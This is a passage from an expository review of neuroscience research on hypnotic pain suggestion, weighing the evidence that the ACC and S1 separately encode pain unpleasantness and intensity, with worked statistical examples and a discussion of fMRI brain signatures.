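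People who showed larger changes while listening to the suggestions also showed larger changes in their brain responses to the shocks, with increases after the suggestion for more pain and decreases after the suggestion for less. For both suggestions, the affected areas included the cingulate cortex and the insula. This is a correlation across a small group of people, so it may reflect how attentive or suggestible they were. The experiment also provides little evidence about separating intensity from unpleasantness, because Desmarteaux and colleagues did not design the suggestions for that. The two ratings correlated so strongly (between 0.76 and 0.95) that they reported only the intensity results.

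Suggestion can also affect the spinal cord. A painful shock to a nerve in the leg triggers the R-III reflex, which contracts a muscle to pull the leg away. Researchers measure the reflex by recording the muscle's electrical activity. In 1995 Kiernan, Price and colleagues found that hypnotic suggestions for pain relief made the reflex smaller and lowered ratings of both intensity and unpleasantness. According to the review *Neural Mechanisms of Hypnotic Analgesia*, the reduction in the reflex is linearly related to the reduction in the sensory side of pain. Messages from the brain probably weaken the signal in the spinal cord, as Melzack and Wall's gate control theory allows. In the successive-stage model, a weaker signal would lower I, and U would fall with it. This weakening would not explain how a pain can become less unpleasant while staying equally strong.

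Scalp recordings show when suggestion takes effect. A shock produces a series of small voltage changes called evoked potentials. The earliest ones mostly reflect the signal arriving in the cortex, while later ones depend more on attention and on how much the shock matters to the person. De Pascalis and colleagues selected 10 highly suggestible and 10 barely suggestible women from a group of 79. They measured a negative wave about 140 milliseconds after the shock and a positive wave at about 200 milliseconds. In the highly suggestible women under hypnosis, both waves were smaller after the glove suggestion. After the vice suggestion, both were larger than after an instruction to relax. The barely suggestible women showed no significant differences.

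*Toward a Predictive Coding Account of Hypnotic Hypoalgesia* (De Pascalis, 2026) reports that, across the wider literature, suggestion changes the later waves more consistently than the early ones. On this evidence, suggestion often alters how the brain processes a pain signal more than whether the signal arrives. That does not fit easily with the spinal reflex results, which point to a weaker signal from the start. Both may be right for different suggestions, since imagining a numb hand may not work the same way as deciding that a pain is harmless.

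De Pascalis explains the findings with predictive coding, the theory that the brain combines its expectations with incoming signals and gives more weight to whichever seems more reliable. A suggestion that the hand is numb would strengthen the expectation of numbness, so the brain would give less weight to the pain signal. The account is plausible, but it is consistent with changes in early waves, late waves or both, so the present results are a weak test of it.

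Hypnosis may reduce pain differently from distraction. Miltner, Franz and Naumann (2024), in *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain*, describe an experiment in which Houzé and colleagues compared the two. Both lowered pain, but theta activity, a slow rhythm in the brain's electrical signals, was lower during distraction than during hypnotic pain relief. Theta did not differ between hypnotic suggestions for less pain and for more pain, so it does not track how much pain people feel, though it may show that they are concentrating on a suggestion.

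### Whether people only report what the suggestion asked for

Participants who have just been told that the water will bother them less know which rating the researchers hope will fall. They could lower that rating to be polite or cooperative while feeling the same as before. The link between suggestibility and the targeted rating does not rule this out, because the Stanford scale gives points for doing what the hypnotist suggests. A person who merely complies would score well on the scale and also change the targeted rating.

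Rainville's heart-rate data are harder to explain as compliance. In Experiment 2, people whose heart rate rose more in the hot water also rated it as more unpleasant, but the rise did not correlate with their intensity ratings. Few people can raise their heart rate by a chosen amount to match a rating they are about to give. But people can raise it indirectly by imagining something frightening, and relaxing slows the heart whether or not it makes pain easier to bear.

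Later results weaken the evidence for a link between heart rate and unpleasantness. Hofbauer's participants rated the water as much more unpleasant after suggestions for stronger pain than for weaker pain, yet their heart rates rose by almost the same amount, 3.8 and 3.6 beats per minute. Perhaps heart rate follows unpleasantness only when a suggestion targets unpleasantness directly, or ten people were too few to show the effect. Heart rate can also change without a matching change in reported pain. In *Cognitive Modulation of Psychophysical, Respiratory and Autonomic Responses to Cold Pressor Test*, people received suggestions without hypnosis while holding a hand in very cold water. Only highly suggestible people reported less intense pain, but the others' heart rate and breathing responded to the suggestions in a similar way to theirs.

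The spinal reflex is stronger evidence than the evoked potentials that hypnosis does more than change what people say, because people have little direct control over the reflex's size. A person who pays less attention to a shock can have smaller late waves in the evoked potentials without any change in pain. The review *Hypnoanalgesia and the study of pain experience* also describes an experiment in which hypnotists suggested pain without any painful stimulus. These suggestions raised activity in regions that respond to pain, including the cingulate cortex and insula, more than imagining the pain did. People who were only pretending would have had no obvious reason to show this difference.

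Other recordings fit this defence less well. Miltner and colleagues describe an experiment by Croft and colleagues in which fast electrical activity over the front of the brain, known as gamma activity, predicted how much pain people reported. Under hypnosis, it still predicted the reports of people with low suggestibility but no longer predicted those of highly suggestible people. De Pascalis and colleagues likewise found that hypnosis weakened the association between changes in pain ratings and changes in S1 activity. Hypnosis may weaken these links by altering how the brain produces pain. But the links would also weaken if highly suggestible people reported what the hypnotist had asked for instead of what they felt.

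De Pascalis thinks biased reporting alone is unlikely to explain hypnotic pain relief, which is reasonable given the reflex results. But those results do not show whether people can change unpleasantness alone. A suggestion to mind the heat less might actually weaken both dimensions, while people keep their intensity rating steady because the hypnotist has told them that the sensation will stay the same. Their pain relief would be real, but the separation between the ratings would come from compliance. Kiernan's reflex study cannot rule this out because both ratings fell. Rainville's heart-rate correlation and the change in cingulate activity are more direct evidence on this question because they come from suggestions about unpleasantness.

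In a stricter experiment, researchers would also ask people with low suggestibility to fake the ratings of a good hypnotic subject. These people could probably fake the ratings easily, but if their heart rates and brain responses differed from those of the hypnotised group, compliance would be a much weaker explanation for the change in unpleasantness.

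## The two PET experiments behind the claimed double dissociation

Rainville, Hofbauer and their colleagues in Montreal looked for evidence beyond the ratings by measuring blood flow in the brain while people acted on the suggestions. The suggestions were about unpleasantness in the first experiment, published as *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), and about intensity in the second, published as *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain* (2001). Comparing the two results, the team concluded that the ACC and S1 contribute differently to pain.

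### Suggestions about unpleasantness

The first experiment had eight participants. Stankewitz and colleagues later complained that they could find no sample size for it, but Rainville gave the number in *Neural Bases of Hypnosis*, an exchange on a conference website in December 1998. According to Rainville, the team picked people from earlier rating experiments, each with 20 to 24 participants, choosing those with the highest suggestibility, the largest changes in unpleasantness and the smallest changes in intensity. The brain data therefore come from people with an unusual ability to change one rating and not the other, although the selection did not guarantee the result, because they gave new ratings in the scanner.

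As in Hofbauer's experiment, people held their left hand in warm or painfully hot water for about a minute and then gave both ratings. Here the hot water was between 45 and 47.5°C, adjusted for each person to produce pain ratings between 40 and 60 out of 100. The conditions also came in the same order, according to *Cerebral mechanisms of hypnotic induction and suggestion* (1999), a second analysis of the same scans. People were tested with both warm and hot water in the waking state and under hypnosis alone, but only with hot water after suggestions that the heat would be more or less unpleasant.

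Before any suggestions about pain, blood flow in S1, S2, the insula and the ACC rose more with hot water than with warm water. Hypnosis on its own did not remove any of these responses. When Rainville compared the two kinds of suggestion, the ACC responded significantly more after suggestions for more unpleasantness than after suggestions for less. S1 responded to the heat in both cases, slightly less when people found it more unpleasant, but this difference was not significant. The insula also responded in both cases, with no detectable difference. S2 no longer showed a detectable response to the heat after either suggestion.

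This comparison alone does not connect the ACC to unpleasantness, because the intensity ratings may also have shifted slightly, and a small shift can go unnoticed in eight people. The team therefore removed the effect of intensity statistically and tested whether the remaining variation in unpleasantness still correlated with blood flow.

The method, analysis of covariance, starts by allowing for differences between people, so that someone who gives high numbers to everything does not create a correlation. It then uses each intensity rating to predict the unpleasantness rating from the same scan and subtracts the prediction:

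leftover unpleasantness = rating − (person's baseline + b × intensity rating)

Here b is the average rise in unpleasantness, in points, for each one-point rise in intensity. In an example with invented numbers, b is 0.8, the person's baseline is 10 and they rate the heat's intensity at 60 in two scans. The predicted unpleasantness is 58 both times. If the person rates unpleasantness at 75 after one suggestion and 40 after the other, the leftovers are +17 and −18. Intensity cannot explain this difference, because its rating was the same in both scans.

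Blood flow in the ACC correlated with the leftover unpleasantness, most strongly in the part that had responded to painful heat. ACC blood flow therefore varied with people's ratings as well as between the two sets of instructions. Hofbauer adds that blood flow in S1 did not correlate significantly with unpleasantness.

However, the correlation is limited because the calculation can remove only the intensity that people report. If people kept their intensity ratings steady out of compliance while the whole pain weakened, some of the change in felt intensity would remain after the calculation.

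Rainville also plotted the correlation at the place where it was strongest. Picking the strongest result from many places tends to select one where chance has strengthened the correlation, so the plot probably makes the relation look tighter than it is. This does not mean the correlation is spurious, since the team tested it for significance.

A third limit is that participants received suggestions about pain only with hot water. Nobody was scanned with a hand in warm water after being told it would be horrible, so we can't tell whether the suggestion raises activity in the ACC even without pain. Someone who expects a horrible minute may be afraid or ready to pull the hand out. Either could raise blood flow in the cingulate cortex, and either would probably go with higher unpleasantness ratings.

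### Suggestions about intensity

For the second experiment, the team scanned the ten volunteers whom Hofbauer had chosen from 22. There were four men and six women, aged 20 to 35. Each session consisted of 12 scans:

| Scans | Condition | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Ordinary waking state | Two warm, two hot |
| 5–8 | Hypnosis without pain suggestions | Two warm, two hot |
| 9–10 | Suggestions for stronger pain | Hot |
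| 11–12 | Suggestions for weaker pain | Hot |

Half the time, the suggestions for weaker pain came first. The researchers injected the tracer as the hand went into the bath and waited 12 to 15 minutes between scans for it to decay. They used the first 40 seconds of each scan, which had given clearer signals in earlier work.

They then looked for differences in four regions on the right side of the brain, opposite the hand. In each region, they searched within 15 mm of where the first experiment had found pain-related activity. They expressed each difference as a t-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate). They counted a t-score of at least 2.5 as significant.

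As in the first experiment, all four regions responded to painful heat before any suggestions about pain, and they continued to respond afterwards. The direct comparison between suggestions for stronger and weaker pain gave a more mixed picture:

| Region | More minus less unpleasant (first experiment) | Stronger minus weaker pain (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| ACC | Higher, significant | Higher, not significant (t = 1.43) |
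| S1 | Slightly lower, not significant | Higher, significant (t = 2.91) |
| S2 | No response to heat detected after either suggestion | Higher, not significant (t = 2.28) |
| Insula | No difference | Higher in the middle (t = 3.00), lower at the front (t = −2.62) |

The double dissociation is in the first two rows, where each kind of suggestion significantly changed one region and not the other.

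In the second experiment, the increase in the middle of the insula was at least as strong as the one in S1, and S2 narrowly missed the threshold. S2 activity was also significantly lower after suggestions for weaker pain than during hypnosis without pain suggestions. S1 activity did not differ significantly from hypnosis alone after either suggestion, so Hofbauer could not tell whether the suggestions for stronger pain had raised it, the suggestions for weaker pain had lowered it, or both.

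The second experiment helped explain the missing S2 response in the first. The team had thought that S2 might have stopped responding because of repeated exposure to the heat, but S2 kept responding in the second experiment, where exposure was also repeated. Hofbauer proposed instead that S2 activity had dropped in the first experiment because the suggestions drew less attention to the sensation. That would fit a sensory role for S2, although a response that falls below the threshold in eight people may still be present.

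### Why a significant and a non-significant result may not differ

A single dissociation, in which suggestions about unpleasantness change the ACC but not S1, could arise because S1 is harder to change or measure. The second experiment showed that suggestion can produce a detectable change in S1, which makes the lack of change in the first experiment more informative. But a double dissociation also requires suggestions about intensity to affect the ACC less than suggestions about unpleasantness do. The team inferred this because the ACC changed significantly in the first experiment and not in the second.

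The inference is unsafe, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that suggestions about unpleasantness change blood flow in the ACC by 5 units, with a standard error of 2, and that suggestions about intensity change it by 3 units, also with a standard error of 2. The first change is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is significant by the usual standard of about 2. The second is 1.5 standard errors from zero, which is not. But the difference between the changes is only 2 units, and because both estimates are uncertain, its standard error is larger than either of theirs:

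√(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8

A difference of 2 ± 2.8 could easily arise by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.5 to 7.5, so the ACC might respond much more to suggestions about unpleasantness, equally to both, or somewhat more to suggestions about intensity. The actual t-score in the second experiment was 1.43, close to the 1.5 in this example.

Two experiments of this size could easily disagree by chance. If each had a 60% chance of detecting the same real change in the ACC, the first would detect it and the second would miss it in 24% of cases (0.6 × 0.4). Larger groups would help, but they would need about eight times as many people. For a true difference of 2 units to reach two standard errors, the standard error would have to fall from 2.8 to 1, and standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants. The groups would therefore need about 64 and 80 people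 instead of 8 and 10.

A proper test would compare all four changes at once. The next table adds invented figures for S1 that go in the same directions as the real ones:

| Region | Unpleasantness suggestions | Intensity suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 5 ± 2 | 3 ± 2 | 2 ± 2.8 |
| S1 | −1 ± 2 | 6 ± 2 | −7 ± 2.8 |

Statisticians would test for an interaction, meaning whether the two differences in the last column differ from each other. The gap between 2 and −7 is 9, with a standard error of 4, so the interaction is significant, but most of it comes from S1. With these numbers, one could say that S1 responds more to suggestions about intensity, but the ACC might respond equally to both kinds of suggestion. To show a double dissociation, the researchers would therefore need more than a significant interaction. They would also have to show the difference in the ACC separately.

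The team did not report a test of this kind, but described which results were significant in each experiment. A formal comparison would also have had to account for the team having selected the two groups differently. The first group was good at changing unpleasantness while keeping intensity steady, and the second was good at changing intensity. The second group also had a wider range of suggestibility, although the average difference between the groups was not significant. If the ACC responds more in highly suggestible people, part of the contrast between the experiments could be due to differences between the groups rather than the suggestions.

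The second experiment's comparison of S1 and the ACC avoids this problem because it involves the same ten people, but the result is no clearer. The t-scores were 2.91 and 1.43, a gap of 1.48. If both changes had the same standard error and their errors were independent, the gap's standard error would be 1.41 (the square root of 2), so the gap would be only about one standard error. Errors in two regions of the same brain are probably related, which would make the comparison more precise, but their correlation would have to be above about 0.7 for the gap to be significant.

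### Small regions and blurred scans

The researchers blurred the scans before analysing them to reduce noise and make up for some of the differences between people's brains. In the second experiment, their filter spread a single point of activity into a patch 14 mm wide at half its peak height, which is a lot of blurring for regions this small. It would mix the signal from a small part of S1 with the signal from its inactive neighbours, so a real change there could fall below the threshold.

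The first experiment's failure to detect a change in S1 is therefore weak evidence that S1 has nothing to do with unpleasantness, since scans often miss pain responses there. Still, the measured S1 response shifted slightly in the opposite direction from unpleasantness, which makes a large increase hidden by noise less likely. The second experiment also supports the result, because it detected a change in S1 using nearly the same method.

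Some researchers doubted whether S1 responds to pain at all. They suggested that its activity in many experiments came from touch, because the experimenters had moved the painful stimulus from spot to spot on the skin. Hofbauer's design addresses this objection well, since the hand stayed still in the water in both the warm and hot conditions. Attention is harder to exclude. Hofbauer notes that S1 responds less to a painful stimulus when people turn their attention away from it. Suggestions for stronger pain may make people concentrate more on the burning in their hand, and suggestions for weaker pain may make them concentrate on it less. Changes in attention could then explain the changes in both S1 activity and intensity ratings.

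Blurring also makes it difficult to say which part of the cingulate cortex was active. Faymonville, Laureys and colleagues (2000), in *Neural Mechanisms of Antinociceptive Effects of Hypnosis*, give the position of the peak in the first experiment. The largest difference that Hofbauer found in the ACC in the second experiment was about 16 mm further back and 16 mm higher than this peak. This distance may mean little, given the blurring and the small groups, but the two experiments may have measured parts of the cingulate cortex with different functions.

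### Why the ACC did not follow unpleasantness the second time

In the second experiment, the suggestions about intensity also changed the unpleasantness ratings, as the successive-stage model predicts. If blood flow in the ACC follows unpleasantness, it should have changed too. The statistical problem might be less serious if unpleasantness had stayed the same, because the theory would then have predicted no change in the ACC.

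Stankewitz and colleagues made this one of their main criticisms in 2023. They pointed out that unpleasantness had changed without a significant effect in the ACC, that the site of ACC activity had moved between the experiments, and that the second experiment had failed to separate intensity from unpleasantness. The last point is a little unfair, because Hofbauer did not ask people to keep unpleasantness constant. But unpleasantness did change, and under the claimed dissociation ACC activity should have changed with it, whether or not the change was intended.

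The simplest explanation is that ACC activity did change but the scans failed to detect it. Blood flow in the ACC was somewhat higher after suggestions for stronger pain, and ten people may have been too few for the difference to reach significance. If so, ACC activity could still follow unpleasantness, but suggestions about intensity would change both S1 and the ACC, so there would be no double dissociation.

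Hofbauer preferred the explanation that the lack of change is real. He proposed that unpleasantness can change in two ways, which involve different brain areas. A suggestion that changes what the pain means to a person acts directly on unpleasantness and involves the ACC. When a suggestion makes the pain feel stronger, the extra unpleasantness follows from the extra intensity and may involve other areas, possibly including S1.

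In the successive-stage model's formula, U = 0.8 × I + C, this would mean that ACC blood flow follows C (the contribution of meaning and context) rather than U (total unpleasantness). The correlation in the first experiment fits this interpretation, because taking an unpleasantness rating and subtracting the part predicted by intensity leaves roughly C. The analysis that made the ACC result more convincing therefore could not show whether ACC blood flow also reflects the unpleasantness that comes with intensity.

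Hofbauer's explanation preserves the double dissociation but narrows the claim about the ACC. In everyday pain, much of the unpleasantness comes from the pain's intensity. If ACC activity mainly reflects the rest of the unpleasantness, a person without that activity might stop worrying about a pain but still find it unpleasant. The part of the unpleasantness that changed might also include fear or expectation.

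Some evidence suggests that expectation played a role. In both experiments, the peak of activity in the insula was further forward during the suggestions than before them, and the shift was largest when the hypnotist suggested more unpleasantness. Other researchers had linked the front of the insula to the anticipation of pain. During the suggestions, participants knew that the next bath would hurt, whereas before them they could not be sure whether it would be warm or hot. Tölle and colleagues thought that the position of the ACC peak in the first experiment might also reflect the mental work of following the suggestions. Hofbauer replied that his own suggestions had not moved the peak as far forward. But imagining that a sensation is weaker may take different mental work from deciding that it is harmless.

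The ACC also receives information about intensity. Researchers have found single neurons in the ACC of humans and anaesthetised rabbits whose responses vary with the strength of a painful stimulus. In monkeys, neurons in the part of the medial thalamus that projects to the ACC track small differences in painful heat. The ACC could use this information to set how unpleasant a pain feels. Still, its presence there makes a strict division, with unpleasantness in the ACC and intensity in S1, unlikely.

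The team's descriptions were mostly cautious. The title of the 1997 paper says that the brain encodes pain affect in the ACC and not in the somatosensory cortex, but the abstract says only that the changes were "consistent with the encoding of perceived unpleasantness". Rainville described "a partial segregation" of the regions involved. In 2001, the team claimed a double dissociation but interpreted it as "a relative specialization" of the two areas, and Hofbauer wrote that the results were evidence against a simple two-way division. Relative specialisation is a reasonable hypothesis, but "double dissociation" suggests stronger evidence for it than the team had.

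### Other hypnosis scans

A study by Faymonville and colleagues makes a selective link between the ACC and unpleasantness look less certain. They scanned 11 highly suggestible people while a probe on the right palm heated the skin to about 39°C or 47°C. Each person had four scans at rest, four while imagining a pleasant memory and four while reliving the memory under hypnosis. The researchers did not suggest to participants that the pain would change. Hypnosis still lowered both intensity and unpleasantness ratings, whereas imagining the memory without hypnosis did not significantly lower either.

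Under hypnosis, blood flow in the cingulate cortex rose with the intensity ratings, and this relation was significantly steeper than in the other two conditions. The results for unpleasantness were similar. The peak was 7 mm further back and 7 mm lower than the one in Rainville's first experiment, and Faymonville and colleagues placed it in the midcingulate cortex.

They took this as confirmation that the ACC is related to unpleasantness, and said it also responds to intensity. Their data cannot show which of the two the ACC responds to, because the two ratings rose and fell together. They also concluded that the ACC brings about the pain relief, but they had shown only a correlation. Under hypnosis, higher blood flow in the ACC went with more pain, so the ACC may just as well have been responding to the remaining pain. Their statistical evidence was modest. The relation with the ratings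 narrowly reached significance (p = 0.047), and a simpler comparison of hot and warm stimuli in and out of hypnosis was not significant.

Even so, Hofbauer's explanation does not easily account for the finding. In both experiments, intensity and unpleasantness changed together, but only Faymonville and colleagues found a significant relation with activity in the cingulate cortex. The two results could be reconciled if reliving a happy memory changes the meaning of a pain as well as its strength. Alternatively, the ACC may respond whenever pain changes, and Hofbauer's experiment may have been too small to detect it. Faymonville and colleagues found no significant response to pain in S1 or S2, so they could not test the other half of the dissociation.

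Rainville cites similar results from Kropotov and colleagues, who recorded from electrodes in the ACC of one patient who responded well to hypnosis. After suggestions for pain relief, the patient's ratings of pain and distress fell, and so did the ACC's electrical response to painful stimuli.

Later scans of hypnotic pain relief tend to show changes in both S1 and the ACC. Miltner and colleagues describe an experiment by Schulz-Stübner and colleagues in which 12 people felt much less heat pain, or none, under hypnosis. Activity fell in S1, the insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex, but rose in the left ACC. In another experiment, Casiglia and colleagues had 20 highly suggestible people put a hand in icy water. A suggestion of pain relief lowered activity in S1 and raised it in parts of the cingulate cortex further forward. These results support the idea that suggestion can change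 S1. They also show that "ACC activity" is too broad a measure, because neighbouring parts of the cingulate cortex can change in opposite directions during the same pain relief.

None of these experiments repeated the crucial step of suggesting a change in only one dimension. Stankewitz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the Montreal experiments were the only experimental attempt to separate how the brain processes intensity and unpleasantness, though they also discuss a meditation study that examined how people reduce each of them. In their 2021 scanning study, Desmarteaux and colleagues did not target either dimension separately. No one appears to have directly replicated either PET experiment, or published scans of the same people receiving both kinds of suggestion.

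## What later brain imaging shows about where unpleasantness is represented

The Montreal experiments used PET, which blurs neighbouring parts of the cingulate cortex together. Functional MRI has finer spatial resolution and can measure the response to a single stimulus, so researchers could use it to test whether activity throughout the ACC varies with unpleasantness or whether its parts have different functions.

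### Parts of the ACC that follow the stimulus

Büchel, Bornhövd and colleagues (2002) made this check in *Dissociable Neural Responses Related to Pain Intensity, Stimulus Intensity, and Stimulus Awareness*. They suspected that PET had been too coarse to reveal areas of the ACC that follow the strength of a stimulus. They gave nine healthy volunteers laser pulses at four energies, from warm to painful, in random order. The volunteers rated the pulses on a five-point scale, on which P0 meant that they had felt nothing, P1 that they had felt something harmless, and P2 to P4 increasing pain. Three parts of the ACC responded differently:

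| Part of the ACC | Response | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower back | Same for P0 and P1, then a steady rise from P2 to P4 | Pain |
| Upper front | Higher for P1 than for P0, no further rise at P2 | Awareness of the stimulus |
| Upper back | Already different for P0 and P1 | Basic sensory processing |

The upper back part of the ACC fits least well with the idea that the ACC deals only with unpleasantness. Its response differed between a pulse that people did not feel and one that they felt as harmless, although neither hurt. This part also lies next to the cingulate motor area, so it may help turn a stimulus into a movement.

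This does not contradict the first Montreal experiment. The water there was equally hot whether the hypnotist suggested more or less unpleasantness, so activity in an area that follows only the stimulus would not have changed. The lower back part is a better candidate for the change the Montreal team saw, because its activity rose with pain. But Büchel's volunteers gave only one rating, so this part of the ACC could follow intensity, unpleasantness or both. The contrast between the two upper parts is also less certain than it appears in the table, because it depends on nine people showing no further increase at P2.

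Other researchers have linked pain intensity to activity in regions thought to be affective. In *Brain activity sustaining the modulation of pain by empathetic comments*, people's intensity ratings of painful heat were related mainly to activity in the anterior midcingulate cortex, the front of the insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. *Unveiling the Truth in Pain*, published in 2025, still presents the older division as settled, with intensity in S1, S2 and the back of the insula. Intensity ratings alone cannot resolve the disagreement because stronger pain is usually also more unpleasant.

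### Both ratings after every stimulus

Stankewitz and colleagues collected ratings of both intensity and unpleasantness after every stimulus and compared how closely each rating followed brain activity. They did not try to change one rating while keeping the other constant, because they thought such attempts were unreliable and that the natural differences between the two ratings would be enough.

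The scans came from an earlier experiment on ways of reducing pain. Twenty healthy people, 16 of them women, lay in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a magnet more than twice as strong as the 3-tesla scanners common in research. In each of 48 trials, a cold plate on the back of the left hand caused pain for 40 seconds. People then had 10 seconds to rate its intensity and 10 seconds to rate its unpleasantness. In the first block of 12 trials, they simply felt the pain. In three further blocks of 12, they shifted their attention, used their imagination or reinterpreted the sensation. The analysis pooled all four blocks.

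Both scales ran from "no pain" to the most pain the person was willing to tolerate. This wording may have made the two ratings more similar, because what a person will tolerate depends on both how unpleasant and how intense the pain is.

The regression model used each trial twice, once with its intensity rating and once with its unpleasantness rating. The measure of brain activity was the same both times:

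rating = person's baseline + b × activity + d × type × activity + error

Type is −1 for an intensity rating and +1 for an unpleasantness rating, so the slope linking activity to intensity is b − d and the slope for unpleasantness is b + d. Both ratings change equally with activity if d is zero, and unpleasantness rises more steeply if d is positive. Stankewitz and colleagues estimated d for each voxel (a small cube of the scanned brain) that responded to pain. They set the significance threshold by repeating the analysis on 5,000 random shuffles of the ratings.

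In areas where pain raised activity, unpleasantness rose more steeply with activity than intensity did. These areas included the insula, the motor cortex and the paracingulate gyrus, which borders the cingulate cortex. They also included part of the postcentral gyrus, which contains S1, although the peak there was on the left, the same side as the stimulated hand. Other areas, mainly towards the back of the brain, became less active during pain, and unpleasantness rose more steeply than intensity as their activity fell. No region's activity followed intensity more closely than unpleasantness.

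The researchers also measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together. Pain weakened these correlations across the brain, and the weakening was more closely related to unpleasantness than to pain intensity.

Stankewitz and colleagues concluded that unpleasantness is "more deeply rooted in the human brain" than intensity, but wrote that "we can not assume distinct processes" for the two. The ratings correlated at 0.86, and the slopes differed only in degree. A double dissociation would require differences in both directions, and all the differences they found were in the same direction. The team also could not map each dimension separately, because both ratings described the same 48 pains.

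Even the claim that unpleasantness has the closer link may come from how people used the scales. The slope of a regression line depends on the spread of the ratings as well as on the strength of the relation:

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of ratings ÷ standard deviation of activity)

The standard deviation was 14 points for intensity and 17 for unpleasantness. Suppose activity in some region has a standard deviation of 1 unit and correlates at 0.3 with both ratings. The slope is then 0.3 × 14, or 4.2 points, for intensity and 0.3 × 17, or 5.1 points, for unpleasantness. The model would show a stronger relation with unpleasantness even though activity predicts both ratings equally well. In a region that pain makes less active, the slopes would be −4.2 and −5.1. The wider spread of unpleasantness ratings would therefore produce the pattern that Stankewitz and colleagues found,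 with the same advantage for unpleasantness in every region. Part of the spread may come from differences between people, which the baselines remove, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The team could check by putting both ratings on a common scale within each person and rerunning the model.

Random error in the ratings scatters them around the regression line without making the line steeper, so it would not create an advantage for unpleasantness. But it can hide real differences, because it may account for most of the trials in which the two ratings differed. A study of 20 people might therefore miss a region that really followed intensity more closely.

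Stankewitz and colleagues also suggest that the brain evaluates unpleasantness faster and more intuitively than intensity. Their experiment did not test this, because the pain lasted 40 seconds and people rated it only afterwards.

### How a brain signature is trained and tested

The analyses so far look at one voxel or region at a time. A brain signature combines many of them. It is a list of weights, one for each voxel, that turns a scan into a predicted rating:

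predicted rating = constant + w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + w₃ × a₃ + …

Here a₁ is the activity in the first voxel and w₁ is its weight. More activity in a voxel predicts more pain if the weight is positive and less pain if it is negative. In an invented example with a constant of 30, three voxels have weights of 4, 2 and −3 and activity of 5, 3 and 2, so the predicted rating is 30 + 20 + 6 − 6 = 50.

A real scan has many thousands of voxels, far more than the number of scans, so countless sets of weights would fit the data perfectly, including its random error. Principal component regression is one way to avoid this. It groups voxels whose activity rises and falls together into a smaller number of components, finds the combination of components that best predicts the ratings, and converts that combination back into a weight for each voxel.

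A signature has to predict ratings that the researchers did not use to train it. In cross-validation, they leave out one person, train the signature on everyone else, predict the missing person's ratings, and repeat this for each person. A stronger test is to apply the finished weights to scans of people from a different experiment. To find out whether the signature is specific to pain, researchers also apply it to scans of people experiencing something else, such as seeing a frightening picture.

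A brain signature of pain depends on which rating researchers use to train it. A signature trained on intensity will usually predict unpleasantness too, because the two ratings are correlated. If it predicts intensity with a correlation of 0.5, and intensity correlates with unpleasantness at 0.86, its expected correlation with unpleasantness is 0.5 × 0.86, or 0.43, even if it contains nothing specific to unpleasantness. To separate the two dimensions, researchers would have to train one signature on each rating, then test both in an experiment that changes only one rating, as Rainville's hypnosis experiments did.

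### Signatures that predict how much pain people report

The best-known example is the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), which Tor Wager and colleagues published in 2013. It predicts how intense a pain is, mostly from regions whose activity varies with the strength of a painful stimulus. Its output rises in response to painful heat, pressure and electric shocks, but not to harmless warmth, signals that pain is coming, reminders of a social rejection or unpleasant pictures. The NPS is therefore not a general measure of unpleasantness. The unpleasantness of pain may still contribute to its output, since more intense pain in the training data was probably more unpleasant too.

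The NPS also doesn't account for changes in pain ratings caused by a placebo, a mental strategy or a sense of control over the stimulus. To find what it leaves out, Wager's group later trained a second signature, called SIIPS1, on scans of 137 people. They first removed from the scans everything that the heat's temperature or the NPS could explain, then looked for a pattern that predicted the remaining variation in pain ratings.

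Some of the resulting weights were in regions that receive pain signals, such as the insula and cingulate cortex, and others were outside the usual pain pathways. More activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and in the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in motivation, mostly predicted less pain. In 46 new people, SIIPS1 explained about 7% of the variation in single ratings that the NPS did not explain, and the NPS explained about 6% that SIIPS1 did not. SIIPS1 also accounted for part of the effects of expectation and perceived control.

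SIIPS1 does not separate pain intensity from unpleasantness, though it may look like the unpleasantness counterpart of the NPS, partly because its full name is "stimulus intensity independent pain signature". The "stimulus intensity" in that name is the heat of the plate, not how strong the pain felt. Both signatures predict the same kind of pain rating. In the formula for the successive-stage model, U = 0.8 × I + C, SIIPS1 predicts the part of I that the heat and the NPS do not explain. It does not predict C, the effect of meaning and context on unpleasantness.

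The weights of both signatures are spread across the brain, but a single region might predict pain just as well. Petre, Kragel and colleagues (2022), in *A multistudy analysis reveals that evoked pain intensity representation is distributed across brain systems*, tested this in 376 people from 11 studies of heat pain. They trained separate models on 486 small regions, on networks of regions and on the whole brain, all to predict intensity ratings.

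Fifty-one of the 486 regions predicted intensity on their own. Models that combined several systems were about 20% more accurate than any single region or network, and using the whole brain did not improve accuracy further. In four studies held out for a final check, the multi-system models again did better on average, but the whole-brain model trained on the pooled data no longer clearly beat the single-region model.

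No region predicted intensity much better than all the others, and the best one depended on which people's data the team used for training. With all the training data, it was part of the right anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). It would be surprising to find the best single predictor of intensity there if the ACC followed only unpleasantness, but such an ACC would still predict intensity fairly well because the two ratings are related. Petre and colleagues had only intensity ratings, so they could not remove this overlap. Stankewitz's result has the same weakness in reverse.

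The whole-brain model captured about 12% of the effect of temperature on the ratings and about 12% of the effect of expectation. Expectation here changed how intense people said the pain was, so this result doesn't show that the model captured a mixture of sensory and affective information.

### Unpleasantness on a scale that includes pleasure

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, trained models on how pleasant or unpleasant an experience was. They delivered capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, and liquid chocolate into the mouths of 58 people during scans of 14.5 minutes each. People continuously moved a marker along one scale from unpleasant to pleasant. The researchers then calculated two scores from each rating. Valence was the rating with its sign, and affective intensity was its size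 without the sign. Some invented ratings show the difference:

| Experience | Rating | Valence | Affective intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong burning | −60 | −60 | 60 |
| Mild burning | −20 | −20 | 20 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pleasant chocolate | +40 | +40 | 40 |

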